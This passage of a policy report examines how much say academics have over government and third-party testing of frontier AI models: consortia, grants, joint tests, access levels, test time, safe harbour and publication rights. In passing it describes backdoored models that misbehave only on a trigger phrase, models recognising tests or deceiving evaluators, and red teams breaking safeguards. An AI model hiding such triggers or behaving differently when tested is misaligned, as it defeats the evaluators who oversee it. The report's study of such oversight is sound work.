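The scientific meetings in Paris and New Delhi suggest that organisers were still interested in researchers. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) says that so many influential researchers had never before gathered in one place. The institute, as host, had reason to promote the event, but two days of talks led by senior professors is more than Bletchley offered on its programme. These meetings gave researchers an audience, but they took place before the political sessions, and a researcher can present excellent work at one without being in the room when ministers and executives negotiate.

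Nadesalingam's complaint about the chief executives' roundtable is therefore stronger than his complaint about numbers, and it applies to earlier summits too. In Seoul, companies joined the leaders' session, while academics joined only the ministers' session. At Bletchley, the summit he holds up as the model, governments and companies made the testing plan between them. Academics have lost places at the summits since 2023, but they never controlled the tests there. He wants academics to put risk, ethics and governance back at the top of the agenda in Geneva. To influence the tests, they would also need a place in whichever session decides who runs them.

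## Whether taking part gives researchers a say in the tests

Most researchers who contribute to government testing do so by answering consultations, joining a consortium, accepting a grant, sitting on an expert panel or writing tasks for a joint exercise between governments, rather than by attending summits. Nearly all of these channels let them supply ideas, data or labour, but far fewer let them decide what a test covers or how to score it.

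### The listening session of September 2024

On 13 September 2024, leaders and staff of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, heard from academics and civil society groups at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. Alondra Nelson, a professor there, and her colleague Christine Custis moderated. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists fifteen participating organisations. Six were universities, including Stanford, Princeton and a digital university in Senegal, and none was a frontier developer.

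Many of the participants' requests concerned test design. They wanted evaluators to study a model in the setting where people use it, because safety depends on how the model interacts with its users and surroundings. They worried that testers would aim at arbitrary thresholds. They also wanted anthropologists and other social scientists to help with multilingual evaluations, since testers who miss a nuance may also miss a way around the model's safeguards. Participants also asked the institute to cover present harms, such as biased outputs, as well as security threats, and to help outsiders learn how developers had changed their models in response to test results.

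The participants had no power to decide any of this. The published summary contains their requests but no replies from the agency. The agency had already finalised agreements with leading developers on testing before and after release, so the session was too late to influence them, though it could still influence how the agency used them.

Some of the requests resemble later guidance. According to the AI Security Institute, the international network of testing bodies agreed in February 2026 that evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures, and listed the testing of whole AI systems as an open question. The session may have influenced the network, because it was held to prepare for the network's first meeting. But Marietje Schaake's roundtable at Bletchley Park had made similar points a year before the session, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The request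 to cover bias had less success in Britain, where ministers removed the subject from UK AISI's remit five months after the session.

### NIST's consortium

Universities that join NIST's consortium make a longer commitment. NIST announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and work started the following January. Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and the University at Albany joined, as did Amazon, Adobe and METR. In one of the members' statements NIST published, Carnegie Mellon dean Ramayya Krishnan described the consortium as a platform for conversations about safe AI and a resource for researchers.

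It is hard to find out what the members then did. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that membership had grown from about 200 organisations to about 280, but that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. University members may have had real influence in those two years, but nobody outside can check without records.

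On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, widened its purpose to include promoting American AI, and invited new members. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describes six task groups:

- **Testing standard.** This group works on a draft standard for AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST shortens to TEVV.
- **Annotation.** It supports a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in a NIST research programme called ARIA.
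- **Evaluation methods.** It identifies gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluation and ranks them by priority.
- **Bias and limitations.** It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. The aim is to make language models usable for intelligence analysis.
- **Documentation.** It prepares templates for describing data sets, models, systems and tests.
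- **Chemical and biological security.** It restarts an earlier group in which members share approaches to measuring these risks.

Academics probably have the best chance of influencing research priorities through the evaluation methods group, and official text through the testing standard group. NIST's descriptions do not assign any of the six groups to test unreleased models. If the consortium takes on national security research, NIST alone will choose which members join the groups doing that work, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the official notice, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

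A professor can join only through their university, which has to sign a research agreement with NIST that names everyone who will contribute, even informally. NIST selects technically capable applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, so universities get no priority over software vendors (NIST, 2026).

The agreement also restricts what members can say. They may describe the consortium publicly only in a set text supplied by NIST, although they may repost its announcements. They must send NIST drafts of any outside articles, such as op-eds, for clearance. These rules appear to cover only statements about the consortium, so they probably leave a university free to publish its other research. But they would make it difficult for a member to tell the public that NIST had ignored its advice on a test. There are also no public records, so outsiders cannot tell how much the consortium considers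 academics' advice.

### How a zero draft becomes a standard

The first task group's product is what NIST calls a "zero draft", a detailed proposal for a standard that NIST prepares before a formal standards organisation takes up the subject. NIST started the project in March 2025 because formal standards take a long time and many of the people with relevant expertise do not take part in writing them. NIST explains the early steps, and NIST's *Outline* (2025) explains what should happen to the testing draft after that:

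1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to choose and what each should cover.
2. It publishes an outline and collects comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it through further rounds of comment.
4. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
5. If INCITS/AI puts the draft forward, the responsible subcommittee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, decides whether to take it up. The text then goes through their usual process of negotiation and consensus.

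From the fifth step on, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national delegation. International negotiators could therefore remove a suggestion that an academic got into the zero draft, and the academic would have to join a national standards body to defend it.

Academics do not control the earlier steps either. NIST says the drafts reflect contributors' input but are ultimately its own proposals. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's team on AI standards and guidelines, lists four sources of input in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*: the consortium, emailed comments, listening sessions organised by outside groups, and a working group on AI standards. Dunietz also co-wrote the project's first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026).

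Companies use the same channels. BSA (2025), a software industry association, asked NIST to revise its outline on documentation so that it would protect sensitive proprietary information. An academic who wanted fuller disclosure could have sent the opposite comment, and NIST would have chosen between them. Researchers without connections can at least take part, because anyone can email a comment, and NIST has specifically asked for academic papers to consider.

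Even complete success would give academics little influence over particular tests, because NIST has kept the proposed standard general. It considers the field too fast-moving to standardise specific methods. Much of the outline defines terms. Evaluation is the broad activity of judging whether something meets a set of criteria, and testing is one strictly specified, repeatable way to do it. Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A chatbot that met every item in a client's specification but was useless to the client's customers would pass verification and fail validation. These definitions help prevent misunderstandings, but they don't specify which cyberattacks to simulate or what score is alarming.

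The project has also been slow. By 30 July 2026 the documentation draft was out for public comment, but the testing draft was still an outline. In August NIST published for comment a separate four-stage framework that organisations can use to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Grants and research partnerships

Researchers usually have more control over a grant-funded project than over a government document, especially when academics also award the grants. The National Science Foundation and NIST gave $20 million to TRAILS, an institute on trustworthy AI run by four American universities. In August 2026, TRAILS divided about $515,000 among five new projects (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). Academics led both the institute and the projects. But the projects cover subjects such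 as safer drones, public trust and AI policy for local governments, which have little to do with testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

UK AISI's programmes come closer to that work. In its research partnerships, academics and institute staff choose a topic together and usually work on it for four to six months, according to UK AISI's *Academic Engagement*. Early partners included Sergey Levine at Berkeley, on reducing deception by AI models, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The institute also invites proposals on the science of evaluation, including new kinds of test, and publishes the results so other testers can use them.

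Outsiders have also had some influence on the institute's research agenda. It held workshops on AI security at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and turned the discussions into a "problem book" of open research questions. The workshops were not purely academic, but the questions informed the institute's list of priorities for academic partnerships.

The institute has also run three grant schemes. The first launched in 2024, as Computing reported in *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*. The UK government announced the second, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025, and UK AISI's *Grants* sets out its terms. The third and largest, the Alignment Project, made its first awards in February 2026, which UK AISI announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

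| Scheme | Total | Awards | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | 20 projects, up to £200,000 each | Risks from the use of AI across society and infrastructure |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Open questions in AI security and safety, such as cyberattacks and misuse |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, from several funders | 60 projects, £50,000 to £1 million each | Making AI systems do what people intend |

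These are large sums for academic research, but the government's October 2026 budget plans gave the institute itself an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Most of the grant money also goes to alignment, which is mainly about building better-behaved systems. One Alignment Project grant supports economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI.

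Academics propose the projects, and UK AISI sets the priorities and helps refine the proposals. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. After a first assessment, 101 applicants worked with the institute's staff on their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Academics also have some influence through the project's advisory board, where Kolter and Yoshua Bengio sit, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The Challenge Fund gives each shortlisted applicant a sponsor on the institute's staff, holds regular progress meetings and pays monthly in arrears once researchers report on their milestones. This is ordinary supervision of public money, and it still leaves researchers a good deal of freedom over their methods.

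Some of this work could easily change the tests that unreleased models face. For example, one of the systemic safety grants went to Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford for a project on evaluating and certifying AI agents that operate a computer, according to UK AISI. The institute tells applicants that their research "could be applied to real world model testing", without promising that it will be. The benefits it advertises include experts' time and, in some cases, computing credits, but not access to unreleased models. A grant holder's test would therefore normally reach such a model only if the institute's staff chose to adopt and run it.

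The largest scheme may also be a one-off. In February 2026 UK AISI said applications for another round would open in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

### The European code and scientific panel

The European Union has come closer to giving academics drafting power. The EU AI Office appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the working groups for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They included Bengio and Schaake, as well as Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel of Stanford. Companies, governments and campaign groups commented on successive drafts, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, which the Commission published in July 2025.

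University researchers therefore helped write the code's requirements that tests be valid and reproducible. This gave them authority over the rules for evaluation, which few academics have had elsewhere. That authority is limited because the Commission had to accept the code, developers can decline to sign it, and those who sign still choose most of their own tests.

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, chosen by the Commission. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at European level. It can help develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, and the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. These powers are more specific than anything NIST offers its consortium, but the Commission still decides whether to act on an alert or use the panel's experts for an evaluation.

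### Who wrote the network's guidance

Academics have less visible authority in the international network of testing bodies, although it meets alongside their conferences. In 2025, its members held technical workshops in San Diego during NeurIPS and talked to researchers and industry. The AI Security Institute credits the resulting points of consensus to the network's members, and the open questions to discussions between members and the AI industry.

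In 2026 the network met in Seoul during another leading research conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions industry leaders and civil society organisations as the network's guests. Member institutes wrote the three follow-up papers:

- Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including how to build realistic test environments.
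- Canada's argued for maximum openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except for details that would help attackers or spoil the test.
- France's advised evaluators with little time or money to work out first which decision a test will inform, and which results would change it.

Academics at the conferences may well have contributed ideas in conversation. They can also contribute indirectly in writing, because the network's guidance builds on NIST's draft on benchmark tests, and researchers, including some at Princeton, commented on that draft. Neither the conversations nor the comments gave them authority over the final text.

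### Who ran the joint tests

The network's joint tests offer better evidence, because their reports record who did what. Adan and colleagues went through the reports of all three exercises published by October 2026. For each exercise, they recorded whether each of the ten member institutes led the work, contributed new tasks or methods, or only translated, annotated and analysed, and whether it ran any models. This produced 29 records rather than 30, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Seven of the 29 contain very little information, because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders.

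In that first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, had one part on safety in ten languages and another on cybersecurity. Singapore ran two models on more than 6,000 translated prompts for the language part. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore and the United Kingdom have a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other eight institutes each have a recorded role in two. The table shows the number of exercises in which each institute did each kind of work.

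| Institute | Ran models | Led | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | Three | Three | Three |
| Australia | Two | None | Two |
| Japan and the United States (each) | One | One | One |
| France | One | None | Two |
| South Korea | One | None | One |
| EU AI Office | One | None | None |
| Kenya | None | None | One |
| Canada | None | None | None |

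In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the second exercise, Kenya's staff annotated the answers in Swahili and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought risks from their own region into the test. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the annotation guides. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya had no documented model runs.

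Money does not fully explain this pattern. Canada is rich but also has no documented model runs. Its staff translated, annotated and analysed, much as Kenya's did. It is unclear from the reports whether either country wanted a larger part. Each may have agreed to specialise in languages, which would be a sensible division of labour rather than exclusion. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so an institute with no documented runs may still have run models.

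The division of work would matter more if it made the tests worse. In the third exercise, the AI models that scored the results disagreed with human reviewers between 15 and 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools, but they do not claim that this caused the errors. The scorers may simply be bad at some languages, regardless of who runs the tests. In the second exercise, the automatic scorer did worst in Japanese, disagreeing with reviewers 18.9 per cent of the time, even though Japan was one of the leaders and ran tests of its own.

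### Twelve African projects

Most of the network's members are government bodies, but Singapore's institute is a centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government designated for the role in 2024 and which helped to lead all three joint exercises on the government's behalf. Other universities take part only through a member institute, so the exercises are an indirect guide to what they can expect. The other half of the study by Adan and colleagues is more relevant, because it includes universities and research communities. They searched for African AI evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025, examined 47 candidates in detail and kept twelve. Two of the twelve are work by Kenya's and other institutes in the joint exercises. Three researchers classified each project separately and then settled their disagreements.

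They asked whether African researchers could choose what to test, design the methods, repeat the work, publish it and continue without anyone else's approval. Eight of the projects had an African evaluator who could be judged on all of this:

- African researchers had no documented independence in the multilingual joint test, where others controlled both the design and the resources. In the test of AI agents, where Kenya contributed to the design, they had minimal independence.
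- Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench are benchmarks that African researchers designed but ran on resources they did not control. All three had partial independence. So did Lelapa AI, a South African company that had partial control over its resources.
- Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a project at two South African universities, controlled both. Only these two reached high independence.

Uhura was partly independent of the companies whose models it tested. The research community Masakhane designed it to test scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. The team ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. It published its results but had only black-box access, which either company could have ended. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of money and computing,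 each with its own application.

SAfriSenti is the most encouraging case for universities. Its researchers collected more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages, labelled their sentiment with help from native speakers, and tested existing language models on them. They used university computers and some paid cloud services, with no dedicated funding. The main limit was their reliance on volunteers. The project shows that a university can control a whole evaluation at modest cost if the models are available and small enough to run. It is much less relevant to tests of frontier models. None of the twelve projects documents access to a model before release or to the inner workings of a proprietary one.

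Lack of computing power was not always what kept researchers from having a say in the tests. In a project led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied pregnancy ultrasound scans for testing an AI system. The system ran on a single consumer graphics card, but researchers in Spain did all the design and analysis. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images.

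In none of the projects did authority over design alone give researchers more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team that cannot run its own test cannot be fully independent. The twelve projects are also not a representative sample, because they are the ones with good public records. The joint exercises do not independently confirm the African findings, because two of the three appear in both halves of the study.

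The finding still usefully describes what a test designer lacks without the means to run the test. A flaw in a test may show up only when a model attempts it, as happened with UK AISI's Cooling Tower network. An academic who had written that test and handed it over would have depended on the institute to notice the problem, share the records and pay for another run. Kenya's staff helped to analyse the records of the cyber tests, but they had no documented right to rerun or reuse anything.

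Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test should lead at least one strand, including its measures and scoring, and have direct access to the models. They also want multi-year terms that let participants publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. A testing body could offer most of this to a university partner for models already on the market. For an unreleased model, it would also need the developer's consent.

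## Whether academics can get access, time and legal protection

When a company lets outsiders test an unreleased model, it decides which version they see, how much of the model's workings they can examine, how long they have and what they may publish. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that testing was voluntary, that companies decided who could do it, and that evaluators with no existing ties to a company got limited access. Most university researchers have no such ties. They can test public models on their own, but the companies' terms of service may forbid the most useful experiments.

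### What each level of access can show

In 2024 the MIT researcher Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders cannot audit a model properly with black-box access alone. One reason is that a model may contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. A tester who does not know the phrase could send millions of prompts without finding it.

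*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a scheme for describing access. Casper also co-wrote this paper, so it develops the older one and does not independently confirm it.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can answer | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version only | Query the released model with its safeguards on, up to a usage limit | Whether ordinary users can get harmful answers | What the model could do without safeguards; anything in time to affect the release |
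| Black-box, before release | Query unreleased versions, sometimes with filters off or the model's written reasoning visible | Whether the model has an obvious dangerous ability or weakness | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
| Grey-box | Also train the model on new examples (fine-tuning) and see some internal values, such as the probability of each next token | What abilities the model's refusals conceal; how likely a given answer is | Problems that only full access to the internals would expose |
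| White-box | Also examine and alter all the model's internal workings | Whether the model is hiding an ability or has recognised a test | Harms that depend on who uses the model and how |

A biology test from April 2026 shows the uses and limits of black-box access. OpenAI gave SecureBio two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 and turned off the filter that blocks dangerous biology content. On 322 questions about practical virology, such as why a laboratory experiment has failed, the newer version scored 52 per cent and beat every human expert who had taken the test. But on a set of protein design tasks, SecureBio could conclude little about the model's ability because, even with the filter off, its training made it refuse so often.

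The remedy is a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests. SecureBio later received one for another OpenAI model, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Testers who want to know how the public product will behave also need the ordinary version with every safeguard on.

Grey-box access makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer reveals the probability of each token in that answer, the tester can calculate the chance of the exact answer in a single run by multiplying those probabilities. The calculation covers only one wording, so the tester still needs ordinary sampling to find answers that nobody thought of.

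The main argument for white-box access, which lets evaluators see a model's internal activity, is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have this access for that reason. They could then look directly for signs of test recognition or deception, for example by training a small program to spot the patterns that accompany lying.

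The evidence that white-box methods work comes mainly from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model. Academics can study them on open models without asking anyone's permission. The methods may well carry over to closed models, but academics can't test that unless the developers give them access.

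Information about the model matters too. An evaluator who has read the developer's standing instructions to a model can tell whether it failed a dangerous task through lack of ability or because the instructions told it to decline. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine model access, information and time into three levels:

1. **Level 1** gives black-box access and basic information, such as which hazardous topics were in the training data. They think it suits a minor update.
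2. **Level 2** adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a detailed account of the company's own test methods. It suits a model that is much more capable than the last.
3. **Level 3** adds the full internal workings and the company's complete test reports. It suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

They recommend at least 20 business days for the first two levels and more for the third. They read the European code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, as already making level 1 the minimum, though they accept that others may read it differently. They also believe companies could offer level 2 now.

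Government institutes have come closest to level 2. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses. A university team could use the same material well, but it would first need an invitation.

### How many days evaluators get

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got four days, NPR reported. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test before public release.

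Government testers do not always get more time. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

University procedures run on a different timescale:

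- **Ethics review.** A committee commonly takes several weeks to approve a study that involves people, and a difficult case can take months. An uplift study would need this approval, while running a benchmark usually would not.
- **Contracts.** Lawyers for the university and the company have to agree on confidentiality, liability and ownership of the results, which can also take months.
- **Peer review.** Authors who submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference in May 2025 learned the outcome in September.

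A professor who started the process with two weeks' notice would probably still be waiting for the contract when the model was released. But most of the steps can be completed in advance. A university could sign a standing agreement with a developer, and an ethics committee could approve a study before anyone knows which model it will use. Peer reviewers can assess the method before the release and the results afterwards. SecureBio did useful work in four days because it already had its questions and its experts' scores.

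Preparation does not help much when a model behaves unexpectedly, because evaluators need time to work out whether they have found a danger or a fault in the test. Academics are arguably better suited to that kind of investigation than to running a standard set of questions quickly, so short tests waste much of what they could contribute.

Developers have reasons to keep tests short. A long test can delay a release and takes up the time of the staff who supervise it. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators report on a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access or fuller information could make up for some of the lost time. Token probabilities give reliable figures from fewer runs, and background documents help evaluators understand a model sooner. But evaluators can use less of that extra information when they have less time.

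Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that tests are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European code of practice names 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but companies choose whether to sign it.

### Account bans and the safe harbour campaign

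Researchers who test public models don't have to wait for an invitation, but they take a legal risk. Companies' terms of service typically forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which is what red teamers try to do. A company that objects can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen reported in IEEE Spectrum that the image generator Midjourney had banned his account after he showed that it reproduced frames from well-known films. A ban can end a study halfway through and stop the researcher from repeating the results.

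In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter that asked AI companies for a safe harbour. An accompanying paper by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues divided the request into two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows its rules on disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for such research.

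One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The paper proposed that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or offer researchers a transparent process with a right of appeal. The first option would make universities formal gatekeepers, though it could leave out independent researchers and small institutions.

Later that month, a US government agency acknowledged part of the problem. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) said that some evaluations are possible without a developer's cooperation, but that independent researchers will sometimes need access. In October 2024, Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on the subject, with speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party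 Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reported that many speakers supported more legal and technical protection, but their support did not commit their employers to anything. There is a precedent in software security, where companies have long had ways to receive reports of flaws, legal protections for the people who report them, and "bug bounties" that pay them.

Lawmakers and regulators have since done a little:

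- In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on generative AI from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law.
- The European code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to what the letter asked for. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. One is to follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot hold up publication for more than 30 business days.
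- The Illinois audit law will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have to publish summaries of their audits, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The European promise is in the part of the code about evaluators to whom a company grants access, so it may not protect a critic who signs up as an ordinary customer. Under the Illinois law, developers commission their own auditors. Developers have also widened access mostly for people they choose, as Anthropic did for METR. These measures help evaluators who already have a relationship with a company, but the letter was mainly about people who do not.

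Even a generous safe harbour would leave academics at the lowest level of access. They could test a released model without fear of a ban, but its safeguards might still hide what it can do, and usage limits might leave them with too few results for reliable statistics. A safe harbour would be most useful for finding weaknesses in products that people already use, but it would not give scientists a say before release.

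### Who decides what evaluators can publish

A researcher who gets early access to a model usually has to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It is reasonable for the agreement to cover the model's architecture or an unannounced release date, but it is a problem if the developer can use it to suppress a bad result. Being free to publish matters more to academics than to a testing company, because a doctoral student who cannot publish may have no thesis.

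SecureBio has published the terms on which it works, and a university could adopt most of them. SecureBio shows a developer each report before publication. The developer can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but cannot remove poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It also withholds biological details that could help someone cause harm, as any responsible university would.

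These principles seem to conflict with SecureBio's place in the bottom tier of Anthropic's system, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. A developer with that power can block a whole report, so it has little need to censor parts of it. Anthropic may never have refused approval, but a university with a policy of freedom to publish would have difficulty accepting the requirement.

Pressure can also be informal. Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* gives the example of people at evaluation organisations who worry about losing access to models if they speak out. A professor with a permanent post risks less by offending a company than an organisation that exists to test its models does, but would feel some of the same pressure if their upcoming papers depended on access.

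Classified tests, such as the US government's cyber benchmark, also require security clearance. In the United States, an agency or contractor must sponsor the application, the checks usually take months, and normally only citizens qualify. That excludes many of the doctoral students and junior researchers who do the daily work of a computer science department. A professor with clearance could advise on the benchmark but not discuss it with most colleagues or publish the results. Clearance is therefore workable for a few individual advisers, but not for a normal research group.

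### Leaks, misuse and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. For example, researchers have used token probabilities to work out secret details of a closed model's size and architecture. At the October 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described research on stealing parts of a commercial language model.

Misuse is a second concern. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a list of ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also mention that people who evaluate several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Universities face a similar risk because many of their doctoral students go on to work for AI companies.

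The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) treats outside testing as an addition to developers' own work. In the approach it describes, internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders may confirm or supplement either assessment, adding expertise and independence.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already handle such risks. A bank or a drug company lets inspectors read sensitive documents in a supervised room, gives them accounts that expire, and records which files they open. An AI developer could do the same and let evaluators study a model's internal workings through a controlled connection, while keeping the weights on its own servers. They judge that level 2 access, with these precautions, is unlikely to pose a significant security risk.

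This is convincing on theft of the weights, because the evaluators never hold a copy, but less so on trade secrets. Token probabilities reveal information even when the weights stay with the developer, and evaluators can remember useful ideas from the files they open, even if their access is logged. For those risks, developers would have to rely on contracts and on a university's willingness to enforce them against its own staff.

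### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Evaluators also have information to protect, mainly their test questions, which a developer could see once they reach its servers. SecureBio shares some of its questions with nobody outside the organisation. It gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot tell which questions a model got wrong.

Software can now hide the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator at the same time. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, described such a test of a Google model in August 2026. It used PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, and worked roughly as follows:

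1. Google supplied the model and the evaluator supplied the questions. Both went into an enclave, a sealed part of a cloud computer that neither side could look inside.
2. Each side approved the code that would run there.
3. The enclave produced cryptographic evidence that the model and the questions stayed private to their owners.
4. The model answered the questions. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and the evaluator never saw the weights.

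Two organisations ran double-blind tests. AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The Singaporean institute is part of a university, so a university body has already taken part in such a test, though on behalf of a government.

The pilot improved on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used the same software with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the earlier trial protected nothing confidential. The 2026 pilot showed that the technique works with confidential material, but the model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model already on sale. The pilot did not show that Google would let an academic use the technique to test an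 unreleased flagship model.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that such tools needed to become more efficient on large computations, and that enclaves required everyone involved to be online at once. The test ran on Google's own cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust Google's technology, though not its staff. Hiding the questions also makes it harder for a developer to notice an evaluator misusing the model. A developer that worries more about misuse than about protecting its weights might prefer an ordinary test that it can watch.

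The US government is also working on ways to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential. CAISI announced a research agreement on this with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that the work will inform voluntary standards and might be used to measure, for example, how AI affects workers' productivity. The agreement does not give academics access to any model, but it could help them indirectly. A developer and a university that both accepted a NIST standard for confidential testing would have less to negotiate before each test.

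### When access produces weak evidence

In September 2026, after leading AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, Brookings asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. It answered that access is not evidence, and several tests that evaluators had carried out earlier that year are consistent with this view.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that after UK AISI's red team broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Although skilled testers had early access to an important model, the public still had only OpenAI's word that the released version was secure.

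SecureBio's reports have a similar gap. It tested GPT-5.5 with the biology filter off and did not systematically try to break the remaining safeguards, so it learned much more about what the model knew than about what a determined user could get from the public version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported on a version that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". SecureBio chose that wording carefully because an evaluator who receives several unreleased versions often has to rely on the developer to say which one customers will use.

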